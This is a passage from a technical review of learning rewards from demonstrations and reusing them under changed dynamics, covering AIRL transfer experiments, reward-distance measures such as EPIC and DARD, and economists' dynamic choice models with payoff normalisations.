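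Another experiment used lists of 100 mazes with three goals. Active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often picked mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. A task that nobody can complete may still be informative, because an expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that the ordinary cells all give the same reward.

The guarantee requires the warm-up, but the warm-up made the results slightly worse in these tests, and Villin and colleagues consider it too cautious. Their demonstrators were simulated, exactly soft-optimal agents with a known λ, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people.

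### Fixing the reward by convention

With only one environment, a learner can replace the missing equations with an assumption. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the average reward of a chosen policy in every state. In their experiment, that policy gives a patient no treatment. This assumption adds n equations, one for each unknown value, and selects a single reward.

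They then ask how errors in estimating that reward affect planning in a new environment. The obvious procedure is to learn the reward first and then plan with it, but any error in the estimated reward then carries over directly into the plan. They instead solve the equations for both steps together, which removes the main effect of that error.

They compared the two procedures in a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. The new environment had altered clinical dynamics, a different discount and a different entropy weight. With 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one, solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss of the resulting policies fell much less, from 0.171 to 0.168, and from 0.0595 to 0.0570 at a higher entropy weight.

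Hao and colleagues treat the selected reward as the true one and don't try to resolve the reward's ambiguity. If withholding treatment has a penalty that depends on the patient's condition, but the convention sets that penalty to zero, the learned reward differs from the true one by a shaping term averaged over the old dynamics, and better estimation would not correct the difference.

### Rewards that depend on the successor state

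All these papers assume rewards of the form R(s,a). If the true reward depends on s', its average changes with the dynamics, so a method that assumes a single number R(depot, street) would treat the average of 6 on the original ice and the average of 8.4 on the gritted street as the same number. Sometimes the equations then have no solution, so the mistake can be detected.

None of these papers counts the equations for R(s,a,s'), but the following calculation shows how many environments a learner would need. Environment i supplies one equation for each state and action:

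E_i[R(s,a,S')] = λ log π_i(a|s) + v_i(s) − γE_i[v_i(S')].

Even if the observer knew all the value functions, an action with ℓ possible successors would have ℓ unknown rewards and only one equation per environment, so the observer would need at least ℓ environments to determine the rewards. Two were enough in the icy street example, where nothing follows the door or the ditch. If the robot could also get stuck in a snowdrift, the observer would need at least three.

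With unknown value functions, the requirement is stricter. Suppose that every action has ℓ possible successors and that m environments share the same discount. There are mnk equations, nkℓ unknown rewards and mn unknown values. Ordinary potential shaping, with access to s', always leaves n dimensions open, and these are harmless. The rest can be determined only if

mnk ≥ nkℓ + mn − n, which simplifies to m ≥ ℓ + (ℓ − 1)/(k − 1).

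Even with two successors per action, this requires at least three environments. The slippery grid, with four actions and three successors per action, requires at least four. If each action could lead to any of 100 cells, at least 133 would be required. More may be needed if some environments are too similar, because they give redundant equations.

Assumptions about the reward can considerably reduce the number of environments needed. If the reward for being in a place doesn't depend on how the agent got there, the modeller can give that reward when the agent leaves. The reward then has the form R(s,a), and two environments may again be enough. Even one can be enough under stronger assumptions, such as the earlier one that only the final outcome matters and a delivery earns the same reward by either route.

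## Experiments that reuse a learned reward in a changed environment

In theory, a reward learned in a single environment can transfer to changed dynamics if the true reward depends only on the state and the transitions are varied enough. Most experiments that test this follow the same design. Researchers train an expert on a known reward and record its demonstrations in the training environment. A learner infers a reward from the demonstrations without access to the true reward. The researchers then change the dynamics, for example by moving a wall, train a new policy on the learned reward, and score that policy by the true reward. They compare its score with that of a policy trained on the true reward in the new environment, which is roughly the best achievable, and with that of a policy copied from the expert, which a policy trained on a transferable reward should outperform.

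### How the algorithm separates reward from shaping

The founding study is by Fu and colleagues. Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy to behave like the expert and a discriminator to tell the two apart. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes the action and f is a learned score for the step. The policy's reward for the step is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).

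Suppose the expert takes an action 80% of the time, the policy takes it 50% of the time, and f has reached log 0.8. Then D is 0.8/1.3, about 0.62, and the policy's reward is log(0.8/0.5), about 0.47, so the policy learns to take the action more often. Training settles when the policy matches the expert. At that point D is 0.5 for every step, and f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which is the expert's advantage.

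An unrestricted f(s,a) therefore ends up as the old policy's advantage function, so training on it reproduces that policy. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues build f from the reward term g and the shaping term h described earlier, and train new policies on g alone.

The discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current policy, so the learned reward can lose the signals that guided earlier, weaker versions of the policy. A new policy trained from scratch on this reward then gets poor guidance. Fu and colleagues also train the discriminator on steps from the previous 20 iterations. They expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it.

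### Random environments, a maze and a walking robot

The simplest test used the small random environments mentioned earlier, in which acting in one state earned 1 and everything else earned nothing. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but learned a shaped advantage when g also depended on the action. When Fu and colleagues then drew new random transitions, the state-only reward still produced an optimal policy. The state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random, because it favors the old policy, which is of little use once every transition has changed.

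In the second test, a point had to reach a target in a small maze. The path around the wall was on the left in training and on the right in the new environment. Only AIRL with a state-only reward led the point to the target consistently. The state-action rewards favored the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The third test changed the agent's body. The expert was a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that ran forwards. For the new environment, the researchers shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The ant learned to turn the right way and crawl on its hind legs with the state-only reward, but failed to move forward at all with AIRL's state-action reward. The table gives average scores over five runs. GAIL is an imitation method that copies the expert's policy without producing a usable reward, and GAN-GCL is an older adversarial method that scores whole runs instead of single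 steps.

| What the researchers transferred | Score of the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −58.8 |

GAIL had copied the healthy ant almost perfectly, so the change to the ant caused its failure. GAN-GCL learned poorly even in the original task, and restricting its reward to the state didn't help. The restriction helps only if the algorithm can learn a decent reward. AIRL's result was also well below that of the true reward.

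Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can hurt performance even without transfer. On another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward, about as much as the expert, but only 891.9 with a state-only reward. This may be partly because a state-only reward can't penalize the actions themselves.

The transfer tests also suit state-only rewards. In the random environments, the true reward depends only on the state by construction. The maze and the ant run in a deterministic physics simulator, so these tests leave out the ambiguity that caused the reversal on the slippery grid. In these two tasks, g was also a linear function of the state, while h was a neural network. A linear function can't represent much complicated shaping, so some of the success may come from a preference for simple rewards rather than from the state-only restriction. Fu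 and colleagues also chose the changes themselves. Both changes make the old behaviour useless without moving the goal, and this kind of change most clearly separates a good reward from a copied policy.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, ran AIRL in the same maze task and got a very different result. The policy AIRL trained alongside its state-only reward scored −5.43 in the old maze, close to the −5.19 from training on the true reward. But policies trained from scratch on AIRL's final reward scored −27.3 in the old maze and −22.7 in the new one, where training on the true reward gave −6.59.

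This conflicts with the success that Fu and colleagues report, but the moved wall can't be the cause, because the reward already failed in the old maze. It is therefore not a failure of transfer in the sense of the earlier sections. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward is reasonable only for the steps that AIRL's own policy takes. This looks like the problem that Fu and colleagues had tried to reduce by keeping old samples. It is unclear which difference between the two implementations explains the conflicting results. A low score in a new environment is evidence about dynamics only if the same reward works for a policy trained from scratch in the old environment, so every such experiment should include this check.

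Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, trained new policies from scratch on the rewards their algorithm had learned. On four simulated robots, these policies reached between 82% and 102% of the expert's score. The algorithm learns a reward by comparing how often the expert and the current agent visit each state. If the expert spends 30% of its time in a region and the agent 10%, the ratio is 3, and the algorithm raises the rewards along runs that pass through such regions. It then trains the agent further and repeats the comparison. The learned reward depends only on the state, so the algorithm needs no shaping term.

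Ni and colleagues rebuilt AIRL with a different method for training the policy. Despite heavy tuning, it reached at most 19% of the expert's score on any of the four robots. So two groups had trouble with AIRL in tasks where the dynamics do not change.

Ni and colleagues repeated the transfer test with the disabled ant. f-IRL scored 141.1, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a 2008 method that they also restricted to state-only rewards, scored 145.5. They list 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward, exactly the figures that Fu and colleagues had published. Their figure for GAIL, −29.9, is the one that Fu and colleagues gave for the maze, not the ant. These three numbers therefore look copied, and the 11-point gap between f-IRL and AIRL means little. The two new scores are more useful because they suggest that a state-only reward can carry over to the disabled ant under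 more than one algorithm, although both are far below the score for the true reward.

*oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL by learning a separate reward and policy for each of several sub-tasks. On an ant with one shortened leg, it scored 167.1 with four sub-policies and 122.6 with two, compared with 134.3 for AIRL. On an ant with legs twice as long, all three scored between −12 and 5, while the true reward gave 142.9. But *oIRL* moved the trained policies directly into the new environments instead of training new ones on the learned rewards, so these scores mostly measure how well a policy transfers to a different body and are weak evidence about the rewards.

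### EPIC: a distance that ignores the dynamics

Training a policy for every reward and every possible change is slow, and the result covers only the changes that someone tried. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, with a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It replaces each reward by

R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where S and S' are states and A an action, all drawn independently of each other and of the dynamics. If someone adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, the first two averages remove γΦ(s') and restore Φ(s), and the remaining constants cancel. The result is the same for every shaped version of a reward. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores positive scaling, so the distance does too.

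EPIC ignores the two changes that preserve optimal policies under all dynamics, but counts successor redistribution as a difference. In one example from Gleave and colleagues, two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent can slip, the optimal policies differ, because under one of the rewards it is better to accept a penalty of 1 than to go near a cliff with a penalty of 4.

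Gleave and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises one reward loses, under the other reward R, at most

16K × (size of R) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

This holds for any dynamics, provided that no transition is more than K times as likely when the agent acts as it is in the chosen set. If the set covers all transitions evenly, K can be as large as the number of transitions. A grid with 100 cells and 4 actions has 40,000 transitions, and with K that large and γ = 0.9, the bound is 6.4 million times the size of R times the distance. The bound shows that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but an engineer can't use it to decide which distance is small enough.

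*STARC* (2023), which introduced the STARC distances used earlier, also objects that the bound compares the loss with the size of the reward instead of the gap between the best and worst policies. Suppose two rewards disagree about whether the gamble from the earlier example is worth playing. If 1,000 is added at g and −1,000 at h in both rewards, they still disagree about the gamble at even odds. But the large common part now dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to zero. This small distance would mislead an engineer who knows that the odds will stay even. It is fairer if the odds may shift a lot, because the two rewards would then mostly agree.

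### Does the distance predict performance after a change?

Gleave and colleagues tested this in the maze with the moved wall. They computed the distances from data collected in the old maze, then trained policies on each reward in both mazes, with nine runs of each. One reward was learned from direct labels of the true reward and another from comparisons between stretches of behaviour, rather than from demonstrations. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels and comparisons. The mixed data in the table combine random and expert behaviour.

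| Reward | EPIC distance, random data | EPIC distance, mixed data | Score, old maze | Score, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

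Apart from the last row, a small distance goes with a good score in both mazes. However, every reward in the table either works in both mazes or fails in both, so an engineer could have predicted the new scores just as well from the old ones. The test confirms that EPIC can identify a bad reward. It includes no reward that is equivalent to the true reward in the old maze but wrong in the new one, so it doesn't show whether EPIC can identify a reward that fails only when the dynamics change.

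The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make the distance comparison fail. It equals the true reward except near a false goal on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the true goal. A randomly acting agent rarely gets there and the expert has no reason to go, so the distance is small on random data and almost zero on expert data. Only the mixed data reveal the difference, because in them the agent often passes the wall and then wanders. New dynamics can take an agent to places that the old data don't cover, so a distance computed from those data should be trusted least when the reward is reused in a changed environment.

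### DARD: a distance that uses the dynamics

EPIC's averages pair up states at random, so they include steps that can't happen. If the reward is a neural network trained on real steps, its output for a household robot that jumps across the room in an instant is more or less arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore propose DARD, the dynamics-aware reward distance. It replaces each reward by

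R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')],

where a model of the environment supplies S' as a successor of s and S'' as a successor of s'. Shaping cancels as before, but nearly all the steps in the averages can now occur.

The clearest comparison uses a reward called Feasibility, which equals a shaped version of the true reward on every possible step and returns random noise on impossible ones. The table shows results for a simulated robot arm, with distances computed from random behaviour.

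| Reward for the robot arm | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.4 |
| Feasibility | 0.53 | 0.00 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

EPIC puts Feasibility furthest from the true reward, although a policy trained on it does as well as any. EPIC also ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order, while DARD ranks them correctly. However, Wulfe and colleagues never changed the dynamics, and they recommend DARD only where the dynamics will stay similar. In that case, the noise can be ignored, as it is in DARD. EPIC's large distance is the better warning for an engineer who expects previously impossible steps to become possible.

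In the maze, the order reverses. For a reward learned from labels, DARD gives a distance of 0.20 on random data and EPIC gives 0.01, although the policy trained on the learned reward scores −8.0, only moderately below the −4.7 from the true reward. Steps in this maze are so short that neighbouring ones have nearly the same reward, so small errors in the learned reward dominate DARD's comparison. With steps five times as long, DARD's distance falls to 0.02. EPIC does well here partly because the true reward does not depend on the successor state, so a learned reward tends to ignore it too, and impossible steps do little harm to the comparison. Because the true reward ignores the successor state, the maze is also a poor test of the effects of successor redistribution.

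DARD also depends on its model of the environment. Wulfe and colleagues describe a traffic model that never produces a collision because its training data contain so few. DARD may then assign a distance of zero to two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions, unless the compared steps include some collisions.

*STARC* makes several criticisms of DARD. DARD removes shaping but not successor redistribution, so it can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically under the dynamics it uses. Its conversion is not a form of shaping, because the last average depends on both s and s', and it is unclear whether the converted reward still ranks policies as the original did. Wulfe and colleagues also do not prove a bound on how much an agent can lose when the distance is small. Finally, impossible steps can still affect the result. For the delivery robot's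 step from the depot to the yard, S' could be the ditch and S'' the customer's door, so the calculation includes a reward for going from the ditch to the door, which never happens. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that it made little difference to their learned rewards.

### Comparing rewards from few transitions

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, address a related problem in which a data set may contain only a small share of the transitions. An agent that moves one cell at a time on a 10 × 10 grid can make fewer than 400 different moves, but computing EPIC's averages requires at least 10,000. The missing transitions distort EPIC's correction for shaping. In an example with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues shaped one reward in 1,000 random ways and computed EPIC's converted value for the same step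 each time. The values should all be equal, and they were when the data were complete. Their standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Nyanhongo and colleagues propose their own distance, SRRD (sparsity resilient reward distance), which adds four averages to the conversion and takes its successor states from those observed in the data. In the main test, they drew separate samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it on 20 × 20 grids, where a perfect method would give a distance of zero. SRRD came closest to zero. Its lead was largest when the agent could move only to adjacent cells, where EPIC did hardly better than comparing the rewards without any correction.

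Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which of several agents had produced a given reward, in seven domains ranging from grids to hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and more accurate than DARD in 24. This is useful for recognising a reward that has been transformed, but they did not train policies after changing the dynamics, so the results don't show whether a small SRRD distance predicts successful transfer.

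The distances differ in which changes to a reward they treat as harmless.

| Change to the reward | EPIC | DARD | SRRD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Positive scaling | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Redistribution among possible successor states | a difference | a difference | a difference | harmless |
| New rewards for impossible transitions | a difference | mostly harmless | harmless if absent from the data | harmless |

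All four need a second reward for the comparison, and the true one is usually unknown outside a benchmark. Wulfe and colleagues suggest having experts label the rewards in a small set of demonstrations, then using a model of those labels in place of the true reward. For transfer, the labels would have to cover steps that occur only in the new environment.

The Feasibility reward would be a good test of such a procedure. An experimenter could train a policy on it in the old environment, where it works, and then change the dynamics so that some formerly impossible steps occur and receive random rewards. EPIC should predict the problem, but DARD should detect it only if given a model of the new environment.

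## Field data from economics: predicting choices after the environment changes

In the experiments of the previous section, the researchers knew the true reward and could use it to score every transferred policy. Economists do not know the true payoffs of firms or people, so they infer them from actual decisions, such as entering a market or planting a field, and then predict what the same firms or people would do under a new tax, subsidy or price. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, survey applications of dynamic game models to hospitals, microprocessors, airlines and many other industries. They list problems that these models share with other models of forward-looking choice, including the bias that comes from restricting payoffs.

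### Replacing bus engines

Economists call these models dynamic discrete choice models, and John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines is the standard example. A maintenance manager repeatedly decides whether to keep a bus's engine or replace it. The state is the mileage x, which grows partly at random and resets to zero after a replacement. Keeping the engine costs c(x), and replacing it costs φ + c(0). The manager has to look ahead because an engine kept today will be older and more expensive to run tomorrow.

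The manager also notices things the researcher can't, such as an odd noise from the engine. The model treats these as random shocks to the payoff of each action. If the shocks follow the distribution economists usually assume, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a soft-optimal policy with λ = 1. So this is inverse reinforcement learning under different names. The payoff is a reward R(s,a), the choice probabilities are the policy, and the way mileage grows is τ. Predicting choices in a new environment, which economists call a counterfactual, is transfer.

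The ambiguity is also the same, with one free number for each state. Rust removed it by assuming that φ doesn't depend on mileage. Replacement then has the same cost and consequences from every state, so only a constant is left undetermined, and it is harmless because the choice recurs forever. But *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) points out that the cost of a replacement may depend on the old engine's resale price, which may fall with mileage.

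### Setting one payoff to zero

Economists more commonly remove the ambiguity by setting the payoff of one action, such as staying out of a market, to zero in every state. They call this a normalisation, which suggests that it doesn't affect the results.

Call the chosen action J, and let W(s) be the discounted total payoff from taking J forever, starting in state s:

W(s) = R(s,J) + γE₁[W(S')], with S' drawn from τ₁(s,J).

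Now replace every payoff by

R₀(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE₁[W(S')] − W(s), with S' drawn from τ₁(s,a).

For action J, the right-hand side is zero by the definition of W, so R₀ satisfies the normalisation. For every action, the change from R to R₀ is potential shaping averaged over the training dynamics, with W as the potential, so R₀ produces the same choices as R. Fixing one payoff in every state leaves only one reward function consistent with those choices, so a researcher with unlimited data would estimate R₀.

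Like other rewards shaped with an average, R₀ goes out of date under new dynamics τ₂. The error is

γ(E₁[W(S')] − E₂[W(S')]).

This is zero if W is the same in every state, for instance because J's true reward is always zero. Otherwise the prediction can be wrong.

*Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) models a firm that pays an entry cost when it opens and a fixed cost in every period it operates, and receives a scrap value when it closes. A researcher can't estimate all three separately from the firm's behaviour. If the researcher sets the scrap value to zero, the estimated entry cost is the true entry cost minus the scrap value. The estimated fixed cost is the true fixed cost plus today's scrap value minus the discounted scrap value expected next period, which depends on τ₁. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki name eight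 applied papers that set scrap values to zero and four that set fixed costs to zero.

### A shop on expensive land

Suppose shop owners also own the land under their shops. In an expensive town, opening a shop costs 12 and closing it returns 10. In a cheap town, opening costs 7 and closing returns 5. An open shop earns 1 a year in both towns, including its first year, and γ is 0.9. Land prices never change, and owners choose soft-optimally with λ = 1.

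A researcher who sets the scrap value to zero finds an entry cost of 2 in both towns. The estimated yearly profit is 1 − 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 0 in the expensive town and 1 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 in the cheap one. These estimates make sense as descriptions of past behaviour, because an owner who keeps land worth 10 for another year gives up a return of 1 on it.

Now suppose that each year there is a 30% chance that the price of land in the expensive town will fall permanently to the cheap town's level, and that everyone knows this. The table gives the yearly choice probabilities in the expensive town before the price falls.

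| Environment | Payoffs used | Open shop stays | Outsider enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant land prices | true or normalised | 70% | 24% |
| Constant prices, entry subsidy of 1 | true or normalised | 61% | 36% |
| Price may fall | true | 31% | 6% |
| Price may fall | normalised | 73% | 26% |

With the true payoffs, owners hurry to sell before they lose 5 on their land, and outsiders wait. The normalised payoffs leave out this loss, which is 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.35 for each year of owning a shop. In the normalised model, the only effect of cheaper land is to raise yearly profit from 0 to 0.5, so the model predicts slightly more entry.

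Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found the same reversal in a larger simulation. They compared two groups of markets that differed only in how land prices evolve, with an average price of 10 in one group and 9 in the other. They then asked how firms in the first group would behave under the second group's price process. At any land price, the true probability of being in the market falls, because firms expect land to get cheaper. When scrap values are set to zero, the predicted probability rises. At a price of 10, for example, predicted entry rises from 5.3% to 7.3%. Averaged over all land prices, true entry rises from 7.1% to 10.4% because low prices become more common, but the model with zero scrap values predicts 15.1%.

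### Which predictions survive

Economists call a prediction identified if every payoff function that fits the data gives the same answer. The prediction for the entry subsidy in the table is identified because adding a known amount to R₀ gives the same result as adding it to R and then shaping, and the shaping still doesn't affect choices because the transitions haven't changed. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki prove this for entry and exit. They also prove that predictions generally fail when the discount changes, or when the transitions change for anything that affects the scrap value. Norets and Tang (2014) found the same difference between adding to payoffs and changing transitions for choices between two actions. They also showed that predictions are identified when all payoffs are multiplied by one known number.

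Kalouptsidi and colleagues give an exact test for almost any change. When only the transitions change, behaviour is identified if and only if the matrix

(I − γTₐ)(I − γT_J)⁻¹

is the same before and after for every action a, where Tₐ contains the transition probabilities under a. A researcher can check this without knowing any payoffs, but few changes of practical interest pass. Removing an action from the menu is safe if the remaining transitions stay the same. Replacing one group's payoffs with another's usually isn't.

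They illustrate this with a simulated firm whose true fixed cost is 5.5, entry cost 9 and scrap value 10. Setting the scrap value to zero gives an estimated entry cost of −0.5, as if someone paid the firm to enter. Setting the fixed cost to zero gives an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both versions reproduce the firm's behaviour exactly. The table shows the probability that an outside firm enters when demand is low.

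| Change | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry cost falls by 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost falls by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Another market's entry cost | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
| New transitions for demand | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The true firm's replacement cost is 9, so cutting it by 0.9 and cutting it by 10% are the same policy. If replacement costs can vary with mileage, the two policies can differ, because a 10% cut is a tax of 0.05 where the cost is −0.5 and a subsidy of 11.35 where it is 113.5. Rust's own prediction then has this problem, because he predicted the demand for engines at different replacement costs, and one natural reading of that exercise is a percentage change.

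In the last row, every prediction is still right after the transitions change because of two assumptions. The researcher already knows how profits depend on demand, from data on prices and quantities, and the unknown costs depend only on whether the firm was active last period. W therefore doesn't vary with demand, so new demand transitions don't change its average. In the land example, W varies with the land price, so the prediction fails.

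Published predictions depend on the same distinction. One study that Aguirregabiria and Suzuki discuss predicts how exporters would respond to a 20% devaluation, and it sets scrap values to zero. Setting them to zero is harmless if an exporter who quits has only domestic assets to sell. If the exporter would also sell a foreign subsidiary, the scrap value changes with the exchange rate and the prediction is unreliable. The choice data alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

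Identifying changes in welfare requires stronger conditions than predicting behaviour. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the welfare gain from an added payment of known size is identified, but that in general a researcher may be able to predict what firms will do without being able to tell how much better off they will be.

### Two estimates for the same farmland

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also test a normalisation on real decisions. Their data record whether fields in 515 US counties grew crops each year from 2010 to 2013, and in two earlier years for some counties. The state includes the number of years since a field last grew crops. For one estimate, they follow earlier work by Scott and set the cost of leaving a field out of crops to zero, whatever the field's history. For the other, they drop that assumption and use farmland sale prices as a measure of the value function, then calculate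 the payoffs from the Bellman equation.

With the zero assumption, the estimated cost of planting crops is $722 an acre on a field that grew crops last year and $2,584 after one year's rest. With sale prices, the estimates are $1,229 and $1,119. The second pair is more believable because a year's rest lets the soil recover, and a statistical test also rejects the zero assumption. But the individual estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the $1,119 estimate is $284 to $4,020.

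Both estimates predict that cropland would rise by about 0.57% for each lasting 1% rise in crop returns. They have to agree here, because the data identify how farmers respond to returns. For a policy resembling a fertiliser tax, they disagree about the direction. The policy raises the cost of replanting by 10% of what a year's rest saves. In the normalised estimate, rest appears to cost $1,862 instead of saving money, so the tax turns into a subsidy and predicted cropland grows by 32%. With sale prices, it shrinks by 16%. (The printed formula adds the saving to the payoff from replanting, which would make the policy a subsidy. The description and the results fit a subtraction.)

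This comparison keeps the transitions fixed, so it doesn't directly test transfer to new dynamics. It does show that the part of the payoff that can't be inferred from planting decisions is large enough to matter for real farmers. A simulation can't show this, because its designer chooses the payoffs. The field data also included separate evidence, the sale prices, which contradicted the normalisation.

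But nobody has observed the farmers' true payoffs. The sale prices help only if they equal the value of owning and farming the land, which is an assumption about the land market. In the simulated entry problem, we know that 99.8% is wrong because we know the right answer is 80.3%. For the fertiliser tax, we could measure the error in either forecast only if a government introduced the tax, and even then, simultaneous changes in crop prices and weather would make the error hard to isolate.

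### When rivals are part of the environment

A firm's environment includes its competitors, whose behaviour can also change. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show that this adds a second ambiguity to the one from potential shaping. A firm deciding whether to enter a market doesn't yet know whether its rival will, so its choice reflects an average over the rival's actions. Suppose entry is worth 2 if the rival stays out and −1 if it enters, and the rival enters half the time. The average is 0.5, the same as if entry were worth 0.5 whatever the rival did. If the rival starts to enter every time, entry is worth −1 in the first case and still 0.5 in the second. This is the same problem as successor redistribution, with the rival's action in place of the successor state.

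Observing different transition dynamics doesn't remove this ambiguity, and observing different rival behaviour under the same dynamics doesn't remove potential shaping. Liu and Lin prove that if payoffs can depend on the state and on all players' actions in any way, a researcher needs at least two sets of transition dynamics and at least

(MB − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up,

different rival policies, where M is the number of states and B the number of combinations of rival actions. With two states and one rival who is either in or out, that makes three policies. Assumptions reduce the requirement. If only the number of active rivals matters, for example, fewer policies are needed and one set of dynamics can be enough.

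Like the rank condition for two environments, these counts can be met even when a rival's behaviour varies so little that it provides almost no information. For example, a rival might enter three markets with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Ten times less variation in rivals' behaviour requires about 100 times as much data when the payoff depends on rivals one at a time, and about 10,000 times as much when it depends on two rivals jointly.

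Liu and Lin looked for usable variation in data on American Airlines and Southwest, covering 241 US routes and 2,204 route-quarter combinations. Southwest was active in 95.4% of these combinations. If that were its probability everywhere, lowering American's payoff by 1 when Southwest is present and raising it by about 21 when Southwest is absent would leave American's expected payoff unchanged. Under three of the five ways of dividing the data into states, Southwest's behaviour varied no more between groups of markets than sampling noise would produce. In the main specification, the equations had rank 42, too low to determine all 48 unknown payoffs. Even the best-measured contrast that depended on Southwest had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Shrinking the interval to that width would take about 35 times as much data.

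Liu and Lin present this as a check on the data and don't estimate how Southwest affects American's profits. It still matters for transfer, because a model fitted to these routes might predict American's behaviour well as long as Southwest keeps flying, but the data contain very little evidence of what American would do if Southwest withdrew.

### Bounds instead of a single prediction

When the data and assumptions don't determine a single prediction, a researcher can still report the range of predictions that fit them. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the narrowest ranges that the data and stated assumptions allow in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*. For a single quantity, such as the average gain from a policy, the range is an interval.

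In the shop example, the data determine everything needed for the prediction except how much the scrap value falls when land gets cheaper. If the researcher assumes only that the fall is between 0 and 5, the predicted probability of entry lies between 6% and 26%, which includes the current 24%. If land sales show that the fall is at least 3, the range narrows to between 6% and 11%, so the researcher knows that entry will drop, though not exactly how much.

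For such assumptions, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest that costs and scrap values are never negative, or that some variable, perhaps the quality of local schools, affects future land prices but at most one of the unknown costs. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, use restrictions from economic theory, for instance that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability. These restrictions can replace the zero-payoff normalisation and also identify the discount factor, which most studies fix between 0.9 and 0.99. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu found a discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848 for one group of farmers in Story County, Iowa. If that is right, payoffs inferred with a conventional discount factor would be wrong for these farmers, and predictions based on those payoffs might be too.

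Relaxing other assumptions widens the range of predictions further. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2019) computes the smallest and largest predictions as the distribution of unobserved shocks moves away from the one the researcher assumed. Economists often choose that distribution for convenience, much as reinforcement learning researchers choose a model of human error. With several firms, there may be no single prediction even when payoffs are known, because a market can have more than one equilibrium. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (Kline and Tamer, 2024) therefore predicts sets of outcomes that allow for both uncertain payoffs and multiple equilibria, and applies the method to airlines' decisions about which markets to serve.
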